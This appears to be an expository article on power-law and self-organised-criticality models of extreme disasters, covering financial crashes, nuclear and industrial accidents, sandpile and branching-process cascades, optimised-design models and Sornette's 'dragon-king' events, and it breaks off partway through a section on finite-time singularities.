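# Power-law and self-organised criticality models of extreme disasters, from financial crashes to industrial accidents

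## Heavy tails and the question of prediction

Power-law models of disasters describe how often losses of different sizes occur. Physicists, statisticians and risk analysts have fitted them to stock-market crashes, nuclear accidents, factory explosions, blackouts, earthquakes and wars, whose causes have little in common. A market crashes when many owners sell at once, a reactor core melts when it loses its cooling, and a chemical plant may blow up because a valve leaks near a flame. Yet when the losses from any one of these kinds of event are collected over some decades and plotted by size, they show much the same pattern, with many small losses, fewer medium ones, and a handful so large that they make up much of the total.

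Some physicists explain this similarity by a common mechanism, a cascade of failures in a system near a tipping point. If they are right, a bank or a plant inspector might learn something about the next catastrophe from a theory developed for sandpiles and earthquakes. That depends on how much the distribution of disaster sizes can reveal about their causes, and on what counts as predicting a disaster.

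### The curve and its exponent

An event-size distribution gives the share of events of each size. Many quantities, such as human height, cluster around a typical value. The physicist Mark Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest and shortest adults in the Guinness records measured 272 and 57 centimetres, a ratio of 4.8. The same ratio for American towns is at least 150,000, since New York has eight million people and Duffield, Virginia, has 52. Disaster losses tend to vary over a very wide range, as town populations do, rather than cluster as heights do.

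Most studies of disasters plot the exceedance probability, P(S), which is the chance that an event is at least as large as a given size S. If ten of 1,000 recorded accidents cost $100 million or more, the estimate of P at $100 million is one per cent. A histogram sorts events into bins, and Newman points out that binning throws away information and leaves noise at the upper end, where the disasters are.

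In a power law, or Pareto distribution, the exceedance probability falls as a fixed power of the size:

P(S) = (S₀ / S)^μ, for S at or above S₀

Here S₀ is the size from which the rule holds, since few real records follow a power law all the way down. The tail exponent μ sets how fast large events thin out, and a smaller μ means wilder extremes. (Many papers, Newman's among them, quote the exponent of the probability density, which is μ + 1. All the exponents given here are μ.) Taking logarithms of both sides gives

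log P(S) = μ log S₀ − μ log S

Because the first term on the right is a constant, the points lie on a straight line with slope −μ on doubly logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by ten. A bell curve or an exponential distribution bends downwards ever more steeply on the same axes. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when large events are far more frequent than either of those would allow. A line that looks straight is weaker evidence of a power law than it seems. *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* (2013) warns that a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, is hard to tell from a power law by eye.

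The exponent μ strongly affects how rare large events are. When the size increases by a factor of 100, the exceedance probability falls by a factor of 100^μ, which is a million if μ = 3, a thousand if μ = 1.5, and only about 25 if μ = 0.7. Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, gives exponents of about 3 for the daily moves of the Dow Jones index over a century, about 1.5 for the revenues of leading Hollywood films, and about 0.7 for the number of victims in thefts of personal data.

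With μ = 0.7, the factor of 25 is the same from $1 million to $100 million as from $10 million to $1 billion. Physicists call this property scale invariance. Newman gives the example of computer files. If files of two kilobytes are a quarter as common as files of one kilobyte, then files of two megabytes are a quarter as common as files of one megabyte. He also proves that only a power law has this property. In an exponential distribution with an average size of 1, going from 1 to 2 makes events 2.7 times rarer, while going from 10 to 20 makes them about 22,000 times rarer. Events much larger than the average therefore hardly ever occur, whereas a power law has no particular size at which events start to become negligible.

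### Averages and insurance

The average loss is the sum of each size multiplied by its probability. If the sizes are grouped into tenfold ranges, each range covers events ten times larger and 10^μ times rarer than the range below, so it contributes 10^(1−μ) times as much to the sum. With μ = 1.5, each range adds about a third as much as the one below, and the sum approaches a finite limit. With μ = 0.7, each range adds about twice as much, and the sum grows without limit. It also grows without limit at μ = 1, where all ranges contribute equally. The mean is therefore infinite for μ at or below 1. The variance, which measures spread, depends on the square of the size, and the same argument makes it infinite for μ at or below 2.

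When the theoretical mean is infinite, the average of the observed losses does not settle as the record grows. With μ = 0.7, a record ten times longer typically contains a largest event about 27 times bigger, and the average loss per event rises by a factor of about 2.7. Newman's estimate for the intensity of 119 wars between 1816 and 1980 is μ = 0.8, so the average intensity of past wars is a poor guide to the average over the next century. The true mean of real losses is finite, because no accident can destroy more than exists, but it depends mostly on the largest possible loss, and a short record of small accidents gives little idea of how large that is.

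Estimating the mean becomes difficult well before μ falls to 1. At μ = 1.5 the mean exists, but halving the typical error in estimating it takes eight times as many events, compared with four times as many for ordinary data. A few events also account for a large share of losses. By Newman's formula, the largest one per cent of events account for about 22 per cent of the total when μ = 1.5, 5 per cent when μ = 3, and nearly everything when μ is below 1. Bouchaud (2026), in *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"*, recalls that the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot called this "concentration", and that in markets a few extreme days can dominate the result of many years.

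Insurers charge the expected loss plus a margin, and they pool many independent risks so that low losses on some policies offset high losses on others. Suppose two companies each face one such risk and agree to split both equally. Each company then loses more than a very large amount x mainly when one of the two risks costs more than 2x. The chance of that is 2 × 2^−μ times the chance each company faced alone. At μ = 3 this factor is 0.25, so sharing makes a very large loss much less likely, but at μ = 0.7 it is 1.23, so sharing makes such a loss more likely. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) reviews a proof that, for independent, identically distributed Pareto risks with infinite mean, sharing raises the chance of exceeding any threshold, not only very high ones. Researchers have modelled nuclear accidents, cyber attacks and banks' operational losses (from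 fraud, error and failed systems) as risks of this type.

### What "predictable" can mean

People who argue over whether disasters are predictable are often talking about different tasks. The most modest is estimating how often events of a given size occur. Engineers express this as a return period, the average time between events of at least that size. Someone choosing the height of a flood wall can use this estimate without knowing when the next flood will come. But it is hard to extrapolate to larger events. If a loss of $10 million or more happens once a year, a loss of $1 billion or more has a return period of 25 years when μ = 0.7 and of 1,000 years when μ = 1.5. A few decades of data may not be enough to distinguish between these two values of μ.

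A more ambitious task is recognising that a particular system has become dangerous, such as a market full of borrowed money or a plant running with its backup pumps out of service. Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, calls this diagnosis and compares it to a doctor seeing a patient's risk factors without knowing when the patient will fall ill. The signs he lists include slower recovery from shocks, rising correlations and growing fluctuations, though he grants that they do not show exactly when the change will come. A method that raises an alarm every year will do so before every crash, so a fair test must also count the alarms that no crash followed.

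The hardest task is to predict when a particular event will happen. A forecaster names a time window and a rough size in advance, and the event then either happens or does not.

A system may allow one kind of prediction and not another. The physicists Per Bak and Maya Paczuski wrote in 1995 that nobody could predict individual events in the systems they studied, but that one could predict the events' statistical distribution (reprinted in Watkins, Pruessner, Chapman and colleagues, 2015, *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality*). Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, similarly write that theory can predict the overall statistics of how a system responds to disturbances, but often not its response to a single disturbance. They add that it is easy to fit an explanation to a past crisis, so a correct forecast counts for more than a good account after the fact.

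### Three positions

Bak, who introduced self-organised criticality in 1987 with Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld, held that a large event is a small one that did not stop. In his theory, some slowly driven systems move by themselves to a critical point, the boundary between a state where disturbances die out and one where they can spread through the whole system. His model was a pile of sand, on which the grain that sets off a landslide is like any other. He wrote in *How Nature Works* that catastrophes can occur "for no reason whatsoever". Paczuski and Bak (1999) discussed extinctions in the fossil record in *Self-Organization of Complex Systems*, and took a single slope on all scales as a sign of a single mechanism on all scales. If a system is in the same state before a large event as before a small one, there is no precursor to look for.

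Didier Sornette, a physicist who has worked on earthquakes, ruptures and financial bubbles, disagrees about the very largest events, which he calls dragon-kings. They are bigger than the power law for smaller events predicts, and he attributes them to a different mechanism, some extra amplification that acts only at special times. The "king" refers to royal fortunes, which lie far above the Pareto curve for the rest of the population's wealth. Paris is one of his examples, since it is several times larger than the sizes of other French cities would suggest. The amplification should leave traces as it builds up, so there should be warning signs before a dragon-king. *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory* (Sornette, 2026) extends the idea to collapses of political legitimacy and surges of violence.

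Statistical critics think the curve supports neither view. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) applied strict tests to data sets that others had described as power laws, and only some passed. Shalizi, a statistician, wrote on his blog Three-Toed Sloth (2012) that forecasts of mega-disasters depend on the tail being a pure power law, which the data often support only weakly. Physics World's *pondering the power law* reports a broader complaint by Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter, that many power-law studies rest on poor statistics and give little insight into the underlying physics.

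The critics' best point is that even a statistically well-supported power law does not show that a system is near a critical point. Bouchaud lists two other common sources of power laws: growth by random proportional steps, and the mixing of unlike processes of many sizes. A national record of factory accidents pools corner workshops with refineries, so it could look like a power law even if no single factory is near a critical point.

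Bak's conclusion does not follow strictly from his own theory either. Seismologists who adopted it reasoned that "large earthquakes are small earthquakes that did not stop", and *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024) describes how they went on to claim that no informative precursor could exist. But *Statistical Physics Approaches to Seismicity* (2008) cites 1998 work on avalanches in hierarchical structures, in which marked activity preceded the large ones. Bak himself accepted by 1999 that earthquakes in his models cluster in time and space, which allows some forecasting of risk. Sornette's inference also has a gap, because even if the largest events do have a separate mechanism, its traces might be too faint to measure or appear too late for anyone to act. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, add the moral argument that a belief in pure surprise excuses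 everyone from responsibility, which is a good reason to look for warnings but not evidence that they exist.

Nassim Taleb's "black swan" does not fit neatly among these positions. He popularised the term in a 2007 book for an extreme event that lies outside regular expectation and that people explain only afterwards. Sornette groups him with Bak because both treat the great events as unpredictable. But Bak attributed the unpredictability to the system itself, whereas Taleb's definition depends on what observers expected, so the same event can be a black swan to one person and not to another. A large loss that follows a well-measured power law hardly qualifies, since the curve already gives its frequency, but a dragon-king that nobody was watching for would. Sornette notes that before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had data showing that its seals suffered more damage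 in the cold. The public had no such data, and the accident surprised most of them.

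## How cascades produce power laws

The theory of branching processes gives an exact form to Bak's idea that a large event is a small one that did not stop. In a branching process, each failure directly causes a random number of further failures, and the average of that number is the branching number, R. An avalanche is the whole chain of failures that follows one small disturbance.

### Critical branching

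If R is below 1, the first failure causes R others on average, those cause R² more, and so on. The average avalanche therefore contains

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

failures, which is 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. Bouchaud (2024), in *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, gives the spread of sizes around this average. Close to R = 1, the probability of an avalanche of S failures falls as S^(−3/2) until S reaches the order of 1/(1 − R)², and exponentially after that. The power law thus extends to about a hundred failures at R = 0.9 and about ten thousand at R = 0.99. At R = 1 it has no upper limit. The density exponent of 3/2 means that μ = 1/2, so an avalanche a hundred times larger is only ten times rarer, and the mean size is infinite.

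The exponent of 1/2 follows from how long avalanches last. At R = 1, the number of failures in each generation, averaged over all avalanches, stays at one. The share of avalanches still running after n generations is proportional to 1/n, so those still running must have about n failures per generation to keep the average at one. Over n generations, that adds up to about n² failures. The probability of an avalanche of at least n² failures is therefore proportional to 1/n, so the exceedance probability falls as S^(−1/2).

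When R is above 1, some avalanches continue until nothing is left to fail. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, which is standard for independent rare events, the chance of this is about 18 per cent at R = 1.1. The other 82 per cent of avalanches die out, and the failure that starts a runaway avalanche is no different from one that causes no further failures.

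The exponent of 1/2 also depends on no single failure having an enormous number of direct successors, a condition that the loss of a central bank or a main substation may violate. If the number of direct successors has a power-law tail with exponent α between 1 and 2, the avalanches have μ = 1/α, which lies between 0.5 and 1.

Newman pointed out in his survey *Complex Systems* (2011) that critical branching can explain disasters only if R is very close to 1, and natural systems will not normally have such a special value.

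### The sandpile

Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld answered this objection in 1987 with a model that reaches the critical point by itself. The two-dimensional version in *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* works as follows.

1. Add one grain to a random cell of a square grid.
2. If any cell now holds more than three grains, take four away from it and give one to each of its four neighbours. At the edge of the grid, where a neighbour is missing, the grain leaves the pile.
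3. Repeat step 2 until no cell holds more than three grains.
4. Only then add the next grain.

Strictly, the numbers stand for the local slope of the pile, and "grains" is shorthand. The size of an avalanche is the number of topplings that one added grain sets off.

In a three-by-three grid with three grains in each cell, adding a grain to the middle cell makes it topple, which pushes its four neighbours over the limit of three. They topple and overload the middle cell again, along with the corners. After ten topplings the pile is at rest, and 12 of its 28 grains have fallen off the grid. The average load has dropped from three grains per cell to fewer than two. If the next grain lands on a corner, it causes no toppling.

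This drop in the load is the feedback that tunes the model. Added grains raise the average load, and only losses at the edge lower it. When the load is low, avalanches stop before they reach the edge and the load keeps rising, until avalanches tend to be large and carry grains off the grid. In the long run, one grain must leave for every grain added. Since a grain moves only one cell at a time and in no fixed direction, doubling the width of the grid roughly quadruples the number of topplings needed to get it out. The average avalanche therefore grows without limit as the grid grows, which in the branching picture happens only as R approaches 1.

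The critical pile holds an average of 2.125 grains per cell, well below the limit of three, so not every cell is on the verge of toppling. Most added grains have little effect, but the state is critical because a disturbance can travel any distance. (In one dimension, nearly every site does end up at its limit, and the pile then behaves trivially.) This kind of feedback can also occur outside sandpiles. Bouchaud gives the example of an epidemic, in which people take precautions when cases surge and grow careless when they fall, so that R hovers around 1.

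Sandpile avalanches have a different exponent from branching processes. Simulations in *Bak-Tang-Wiesenfeld model for various topologies and ranges of interaction* (2026) gave a density exponent of about 1.21, or μ of about 0.21, on square, triangular and honeycomb grids, provided that the number of grains suited the size of the grid. The exponents differ because a sandpile avalanche keeps returning to cells that have already toppled, whereas the branches of a branching process never meet. The sandpile value is open to dispute, since *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* concludes that two decades of simulation never fully settled how the original model scales. Later models with some randomness in the toppling behave more regularly. Experiments found no robust power law in piles of real sand, but the evidence was better in piles of rice.

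Step 4 of the algorithm also requires someone to wait for each avalanche to end before adding a grain, and physicists have argued over whether this "babysitter" amounts to outside tuning. For the model to apply to a real system, the loading must be much slower than the release. That is plausible for a geological fault, where strain builds up over centuries and is released in seconds, but less clearly so for a market, where trading continues during a sell-off.

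### Sweeping through instability

A system can produce a power law without staying at the critical point, so long as it passes through that point often enough. Sornette proposed this in 1994, and Bouchaud works it out for a pile whose steepness, R, increases as grains arrive. While R is below 1, avalanches are small and hardly change the pile, so R rises at a steady rate and spends equal time at every value from 0 to 1. Once R exceeds 1, any grain may start a landslide that flattens the pile and returns R to 0.

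An avalanche of about S failures is possible only when R is within about 1/√S of 1, because otherwise the power law cuts off before reaching S. R is in that band for a share of the time proportional to S^(−1/2). Multiplying this by the branching density of S^(−3/2) gives S^(−2), so the density exponent is 2 and μ = 1. The landslides that flatten the whole pile add a separate hump to the distribution at the largest sizes.

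Sweeping allows more prediction than Bak's picture does, because a swept pile is steeper before a collapse than after it. Someone who could measure R would know that the danger was rising.

### Efficiency and resilience

In Bouchaud's account of the economy, competition slowly loads the system by leading firms to cut their safety margins. Bak had proposed an economic sandpile model in 1993 with Kan Chen, José Scheinkman and Michael Woodford. Each firm bought from two suppliers and could produce two units or none, so a small change in final demand could spread up the supply chain as an avalanche. Bouchaud thinks the paper deserved more attention than it got, but he notes that Bak and his colleagues chose the production rules to make the model critical, without explaining how real supply chains would become critical.

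His own example is a railway timetable, where a train leaves late if the train or crew it depends on is late, unless the timetable has enough slack. In a model he built with José Moran and others, each task inherits the worst delay among the tasks it waits for, minus a time buffer, and adds a small random delay. Above a critical buffer, delays die out. Below it, they accumulate without limit, and close to it, avalanches of delay of all sizes occur. An operator who trims a generous buffer sees hardly any harm, and so has a reason to keep trimming until a major breakdown occurs. Regulators then insist on more slack, and the cycle restarts. This is the sweeping mechanism, with shrinking slack in place of a growing slope.

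Stocks of parts act as buffers too. In *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, Bouchaud (2026) describes a network of firms that cannot substitute one input for another. As their inventories fall towards a critical level, fluctuations in total output grow without limit, even though each firm suffers only small shocks. Banks' capital buffers fit the same pattern, which resembles the economist Hyman Minsky's theory that calm periods end because they encourage risk-taking.

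In financial markets, market makers quote prices at which they will buy and sell, and profit from the gap between the two. Competition erodes this margin until they barely break even, so when prices start to jump they widen the gap or withdraw. With fewer dealers, each trade moves the price further, which drives away more dealers. Bouchaud cites studies that found no identifiable news behind most large price jumps, as one would expect if the market's own feedback produced them.

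Bouchaud also cites measurements of this kind of feedback. When one firm raises its prices, its customers' costs go up and some of them raise their own prices. A calibration on price data from several countries put the branching number, R, of these repricing avalanches between 0.88 and 0.95. In models of how past price swings feed later ones, the corresponding parameter is estimated at 0.8 or more, which makes the average squared price move at least five times what it would be without feedback. These numbers show strong amplification, but they are weaker evidence of a critical point. By the branching formulas, R between 0.88 and 0.95 gives an average avalanche of 8 to 20 firms and a power law that ends between 70 and 400 firms, far short of a whole economy. Bouchaud calls it an open question why the repricing number should be so near 1.

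Whatever the exact state of these systems, efficiency and resilience seem to conflict, because slack looks like waste on almost every day. Bouchaud recommends that regulators and operators include robustness to small disturbances in whatever they try to maximise, and accept the lost efficiency. He does not regard fragility as inevitable, since in the inventory model enough alternative suppliers can remove the unstable regime altogether.

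He wrote in 2024 that there were "many more narratives than hard empirical evidence" for SOC, and in 2026 that there was still no conclusive evidence. Economies might also fluctuate because firms overreact to shortages and surpluses, which can produce endless cycles or chaos far from any critical point. He expects heavy tails and long-lasting correlations under SOC, but not necessarily under chaos.

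### The accident cascade

In an industrial accident, unlike a sandpile avalanche, damage grows as successive barriers break. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) modelled this in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* and fitted the model to losses from nuclear accidents. In the model, an initial failure causes damage S₀. After each stage, the accident continues with probability β to another stage that does Λ times as much damage as the one before.

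The chance of reaching stage n is βⁿ. If Λ is greater than 1, the last stage dominates the total, so the loss is roughly proportional to Λⁿ. A loss of S times the initial damage therefore takes about n = ln S / ln Λ stages, and the chance of a loss at least that large is

P(S) ≈ β^(ln S / ln Λ) = S^(−μ), with μ = |ln β| / ln Λ

Equivalently, βΛ^μ = 1. Multiplying the loss by Λ multiplies the exceedance probability by β, so the power-law exponent μ must satisfy Λ^(−μ) = β.

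With β = 0.5 and Λ = 2, each further stage halves the chance and doubles the loss, so μ = 1. If the first failure costs $1 million, the tenth stage after it costs about $1 billion and brings the total to about $2 billion. The chance of getting that far is 1 in 1,024. If each stage multiplied the damage by four instead, μ would be 0.5. If Λ is 1, losses follow an exponential distribution, and if it is below 1 they cannot exceed a fixed maximum. When Λ varies from stage to stage, μ is the value at which β times the average of Λ^μ equals 1. (The paper prints this general condition without β, but its solution for equal factors includes it.)

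This cascade does not need to be at a critical point to produce a power law. One appears for any β between 0 and 1, provided that the damage grows from stage to stage. The product βΛ acts like the branching number, since it is the factor by which the expected damage changes at each stage. When βΛ reaches 1, μ falls to 1 and the mean loss becomes infinite, but the distribution is a power law on both sides of that boundary.

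When β and Λ are both close to 1, the exponent is roughly (1 − β)/(Λ − 1). Both the numerator and the denominator are small, so small errors in β or Λ change the exponent a lot. With Λ = 1.05, raising β from 0.95 to 0.97 lowers μ from about 1.05 to 0.62. An engineer could hardly measure this two-percentage-point rise in the chance that an accident gets worse, yet it changes the mean loss from finite to infinite. Sornette and colleagues suspect that real plants lie in this region because designers optimise them.

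The weakest assumption is that β stays the same at every stage. A reactor's containment building may be much harder to breach than a pump seal, and a large fire brings more fire engines than a small one. If β falls as accidents grow, the tail is thinner than a power law's. β could also rise, for example when an explosion destroys the emergency equipment. The model was proposed as a coarse average over many kinds of accident and should not be taken as a description of any single plant.

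### Optimised forests and unequal firms

Careful design can produce a power law too. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle imagined a forester who plants trees on a grid where sparks fall more often in some places than in others. A spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits. If the forester plants at random, the yield of unburnt timber peaks when trees cover about 59 per cent of the grid, because beyond that critical density a single connected cluster spans the forest. A forester who can choose where to leave firebreaks does much better. On a 32 by 32 grid, the optimised forests kept more than 90 per cent of the grid as unburnt timber on average.

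The power law can be derived from a simplified calculation. Suppose sparks land at a rate of p per unit area and firebreaks divide the forest into cells of area a. If each spark burns its whole cell, the expected loss per unit area is p × a. The length of firebreak per unit area is proportional to 1/√a, since smaller cells have more boundary for their area. The sum of the expected loss and the cost of the firebreaks is smallest when a is proportional to p^(−2/3), so a region with a thousand times fewer sparks gets cells a hundred times larger. If sparks become exponentially rarer with distance from the danger zone, the share of fires that burn an area of a or more falls roughly as a^(−3/2). The large fires happen where sparks are rare, because the forester minimises total losses by building fewer firebreaks there.

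*Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle obtain their power law only by assuming two others at the start. In the simplified calculation, these two relate loss and firebreak length to the area of a cell. The objection is fair, but both relations come from simple geometry, and the spark map need not follow a power law.

According to *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), highly optimised tolerance and SOC differ mainly in how they explain catastrophes. In a sandpile, a large avalanche begins in the same way as a small one. In an optimised forest, a large fire begins in a neglected area or gets through a flaw. One tree left standing in a firebreak lets the fire into the next cell, and if sparks begin to fall evenly on a forest designed for an uneven pattern, large fires become more common than small ones. A random forest at the critical density hardly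 reacts to such changes. Carlson and Doyle therefore suggest testing a system by rearranging a few details or altering its surroundings to see whether its behaviour changes radically.

The remedies differ as well. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman and Girvan modelled a forester averse to ruin, for whom very large fires counted for more than their share of lost timber. The best design then cut off the tail of the power law and made disastrous fires far rarer. In this model, the heavy tail results from maximising the average, and a designer with a different aim could remove it. Bak and Paczuski, by contrast, held that no quick fix could stop the fluctuations of a self-organised critical system.

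Losses may also follow a power law because the things that accidents strike have power-law sizes. If fires destroy a tenth of a company's assets whichever company they hit, the losses have the same tail exponent as company sizes, for which μ is about 1. Newman's survey describes the "rich get richer" process, in which large units attract more growth than small ones without any cascade, as one of the oldest explanations of such inequality.

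The economist Xavier Gabaix used unequal firm sizes to explain swings in national output, an idea he calls granularity. If an economy has a million equal firms whose output varies independently by 10 per cent, the variations nearly cancel and total output varies by only 0.01 per cent. If instead the second-largest firm is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third the size, and so on (μ = 1), total output varies by about 0.9 per cent, because the variations of the few biggest firms do not average out. Bouchaud distinguishes granularity, which relies on large units that persist, from SOC, in which large groupings form briefly through contagion.

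Bouchaud rejects the inheritance argument for stock markets, where Gabaix and colleagues had traced large price moves to trades by very large funds. He replies that big investors split their orders to avoid moving the price, and that jumps tend to occur when buyers or sellers suddenly disappear, whatever the size of the orders. The argument is harder to dismiss for industrial accidents, since an accident at a refinery can destroy far more than one at a workshop. Carlson and Doyle cite a similar finding for natural disasters, which are becoming more costly because people and buildings are concentrated in dangerous places.

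### Evidence of self-tuning

The exponents of these mechanisms overlap.

| Mechanism | Tail exponent μ | Role of a critical point |
|---|---|---|
| Critical branching | 0.5, or up to 1 if some failures have very many direct successors | The system must sit at it |
| Two-dimensional sandpile | about 0.2 | The system moves to it |
| Sweeping through instability | 1 | The system passes through it |
| Accident cascade | any positive value, set by β and Λ | None |
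| Optimised forest | about 1.5 in the simplified calculation | None |
| Inheritance from firm sizes | about 1 | None |

A measured μ of 1 would be consistent with a market that repeatedly sweeps through instability, a set of plants with β = 0.5 and Λ = 2, or a list of fires at companies of very unequal size. Even within the accident cascade, β = 0.9 and Λ = 1.11 give the same exponent as β = 0.5 and Λ = 2. The unit of measurement adds to the ambiguity, because theories usually describe the number of failures, while loss records give costs in money. If the cost of an accident grows as the square of the number of failures, the exponent for costs is half the exponent for failures.

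Many researchers have nevertheless taken a power law as sufficient evidence of SOC. *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* traces this habit to the work of Bak and his colleagues, who were interested in correlations, in which a disturbance affects distant places and later times and its influence fades only as a power of the distance. Because correlations are hard to measure, they used the distribution of avalanche sizes as a proxy, and others later forgot that it was one. Some sandpile models in which grains move only one way produce power-law avalanches without any spatial correlations. The definition of SOC has also loosened, and Aschwanden (2026), in *Nonlinear Physics and Self-Organized Criticality in Astrophysics*, lists six processes that can each define it, including a power law of sizes. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with the power laws common in recordings of the cortex,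 and *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* (2026) treats SOC as one of several possible explanations for them.

Watkins, Pruessner and their co-authors set further criteria for self-organised criticality in *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality*. The largest avalanches should grow in a regular way with the size of the system, correlations should follow power laws in space and time, and the system should move to its critical point without outside adjustment. They find that nearly all the hard evidence for this combination comes from computer models.

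A direct test of self-tuning would follow a system over time. In *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process*, Mikhaylovskiy (2026) expresses the condition as a tendency to return to the critical state. If x is the system's distance from that state, its average next change should be about −κx, with κ positive. He tested this on keystroke logs of 4,992 argumentative essays in English. In the finished essays, the similarity in meaning between words fell roughly as a power law of the distance between them, over a range that grew with essay length. When he replayed the logs, he found that revisions tended to bring drafts back towards this pattern, and that the strength of this tendency depended on the size of the revision.

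His method looks for self-tuning itself, which a list of sizes cannot reveal, but his evidence is weaker than his design. Noise in the measurement of x can produce an apparent return by itself, because an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Essays would also be pulled towards their usual pattern even if that pattern had nothing to do with a critical point.

Research on disasters has not got that far. *Sandpile Economics* (2026) reports heavy-tailed cascades in production networks but interprets them only as a "structural analogue" of SOC and does not claim that firms obey sandpile rules. The comparable test for a market would estimate the feedback parameter repeatedly to see whether it rises in calm years and falls after crashes. For factories and reactors, the test would require a yearly count of how many further failures each failure caused, including in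 the many incidents that stopped early. Most loss records omit those incidents and give only the final cost of the accidents that spread further.

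## Why some events may be too large for the power law

Sweeping a pile through instability produces landslides whose sizes follow a power law, except for an excess of system-wide landslides at the large end. These are an example of dragon-kings, which Sornette defined in 2009 as extreme events that differ from smaller ones in both their statistics and their mechanism.

The idea came from stock markets, where Sornette and Anders Johansen studied drawdowns, the falls of a price from a peak to the next trough, in 1998. According to *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes*, the most extreme drawdowns were 10 to 100 times as frequent as the distribution of the others implied. Johansen and Sornette first called them outliers, but they were the great crashes, and statisticians often discard outliers as faulty readings. Sornette therefore coined "dragon king", with "king" taken from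 a comparison with royal fortunes and "dragon" suggesting a different kind of animal.

A dragon-king is defined by both its outlying size and its distinct mechanism, but an event can have one without the other. In a pure power law, the chance that the largest event is at least r times the size of the second-largest is r^(−μ), however long the record. With μ = 0.7, the largest event would be at least ten times the size of the second-largest in one record in five, by luck alone. Sornette and Ouillon describe a worldwide study of rainfall in which the distribution of rain events had no hump and fell off faster than a power law at the largest sizes. They still accept hurricanes as dragon-kings, because a hurricane draws heat from the sea and can sustain itself for weeks, while ordinary clusters of clouds soon fall apart. Accepting events on the basis of mechanism alone makes the concept hard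 to refute.

### Overshooting the critical point

A pile can steepen past its critical point because a runaway avalanche does not start at once. *Dragon kings in self-organized criticality systems* (Mikaberidze, Plaud and D'Souza, 2023) works out how far past that point it goes. In the paper's model, each push adds a little load and starts one small disturbance. Just past the critical point, most disturbances still die out and release little load, so the next push takes the system further. When a runaway starts, it continues until it has released all the surplus load.

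In the Poisson branching process, the chance of a runaway is about 2(R − 1) when R is just above 1. If each push raises R by 0.0001, a runaway starts after an average of 89 pushes past the critical point, when R is about 1.009. If each push raises R by 0.01, R reaches about 1.09 before a runaway starts. Larger pushes therefore lead to a bigger collapse.

The outcome also depends on dissipation, the load that each failure removes. With enough dissipation, small avalanches bring the system back to the critical point and no hump forms. In the branching case, a hump appears once the push is well above a threshold proportional to dissipation raised to the power 2/3, so cutting dissipation by a factor of 1,000 lowers the threshold by a factor of 100. In simulations on networks of 5,000 nodes, humps appeared roughly where the formula puts them, although the researchers had to fit one constant to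 each kind of network.

In real sand, moving grains also cause overshoot by dragging others along. Early experiments found huge avalanches at fairly regular intervals instead of the expected power law. Di Santo, Burioni and colleagues (2016) imitated this in *Self-Organized Bistability Associated with First-Order Phase Transitions* by changing a sandpile model so that a site became briefly easier to topple when it received grains from two neighbours at once. The model produced both ordinary avalanches, with μ of about 0.5, and enormous ones that swept the whole pile. A small patch of moving sand tends to die out at its edges, but a patch above a critical size spreads across the whole system. Kinouchi, Brochini and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic oscillations produce dragon king avalanches in self-organized quasi-critical systems*, obtained a similar mixture from model neurons whose activity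 swings around the critical point without settling there.

### Synchronised parts

Dragon-kings can also arise when many similar parts synchronise. Suppose two faults each build up stress steadily, slip at a fixed threshold and pass some of their stress to the other. If one slips when the other is nearly at its threshold, the extra stress makes the other slip too. Both then start again from a low level, build up stress at the same rate and reach the threshold together next time. Stronger coupling makes synchronisation more likely, because a larger transfer of stress can trigger a fault that is further from its threshold. Faults with different thresholds or rates of stress build-up drift out of sync again.

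Sornette's phase diagram classifies systems by how strongly their parts are coupled and how diverse those parts are. Events follow a power law when coupling is weak and the parts are diverse, but system-wide events recur at fairly regular intervals when coupling is strong and the parts are alike. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* adds that if coupling is very weak relative to diversity, the parts act almost independently and even the power law disappears. It also describes a mixed region between the power-law region and full synchronisation, where the system synchronises only in bursts, which are the dragon-kings. In simulations of blocks joined by springs and dragged over a rough surface, stiffer springs led to slips of the whole system that stood well above the power law.

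Ivan Osorio, Sornette and colleagues tested the diagram on rats, using a drug (3-MPA) that provokes seizures by strengthening the excitatory coupling between neurons. In nine rats on lower doses, seizure energies followed a power law. In 19 rats on the highest tolerable doses, a power law held over a hundredfold range of energies and ended in a shoulder of large seizures, which tended to recur at regular intervals. The experiment is better evidence than a fitted curve because the researchers changed the coupling themselves. But they did not vary diversity, and the drug may have altered other properties of the brain.

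The diagram is harder to apply to a bank or a factory, because the axes have no units. Sornette and Ouillon acknowledge that researchers must first establish what coupling and diversity mean in each system, and that some systems may need different axes. Banks, for example, are coupled both by lending to one another and by holding the same assets, and one link can weaken while the other strengthens.

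### Runaway growth

Positive feedback can make growth end at a definite date. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at regular intervals and never becomes infinite. If a quantity's growth rate instead rises in proportion to its size, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the third takes three, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. The end date is called a finite-time singularity. Such growth could occur in a market if rising prices attracted buyers fast enough to keep raising the growth rate. Sornette's formula for bubbles, the log-periodic power law singularity model (LPPLS), starts from this idea.

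*New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* gives the example of a bar under a constant pull F. As its cross-section A shrinks, the stress F/A rises and the bar thins faster:

dA/dt = −(F/A)^n

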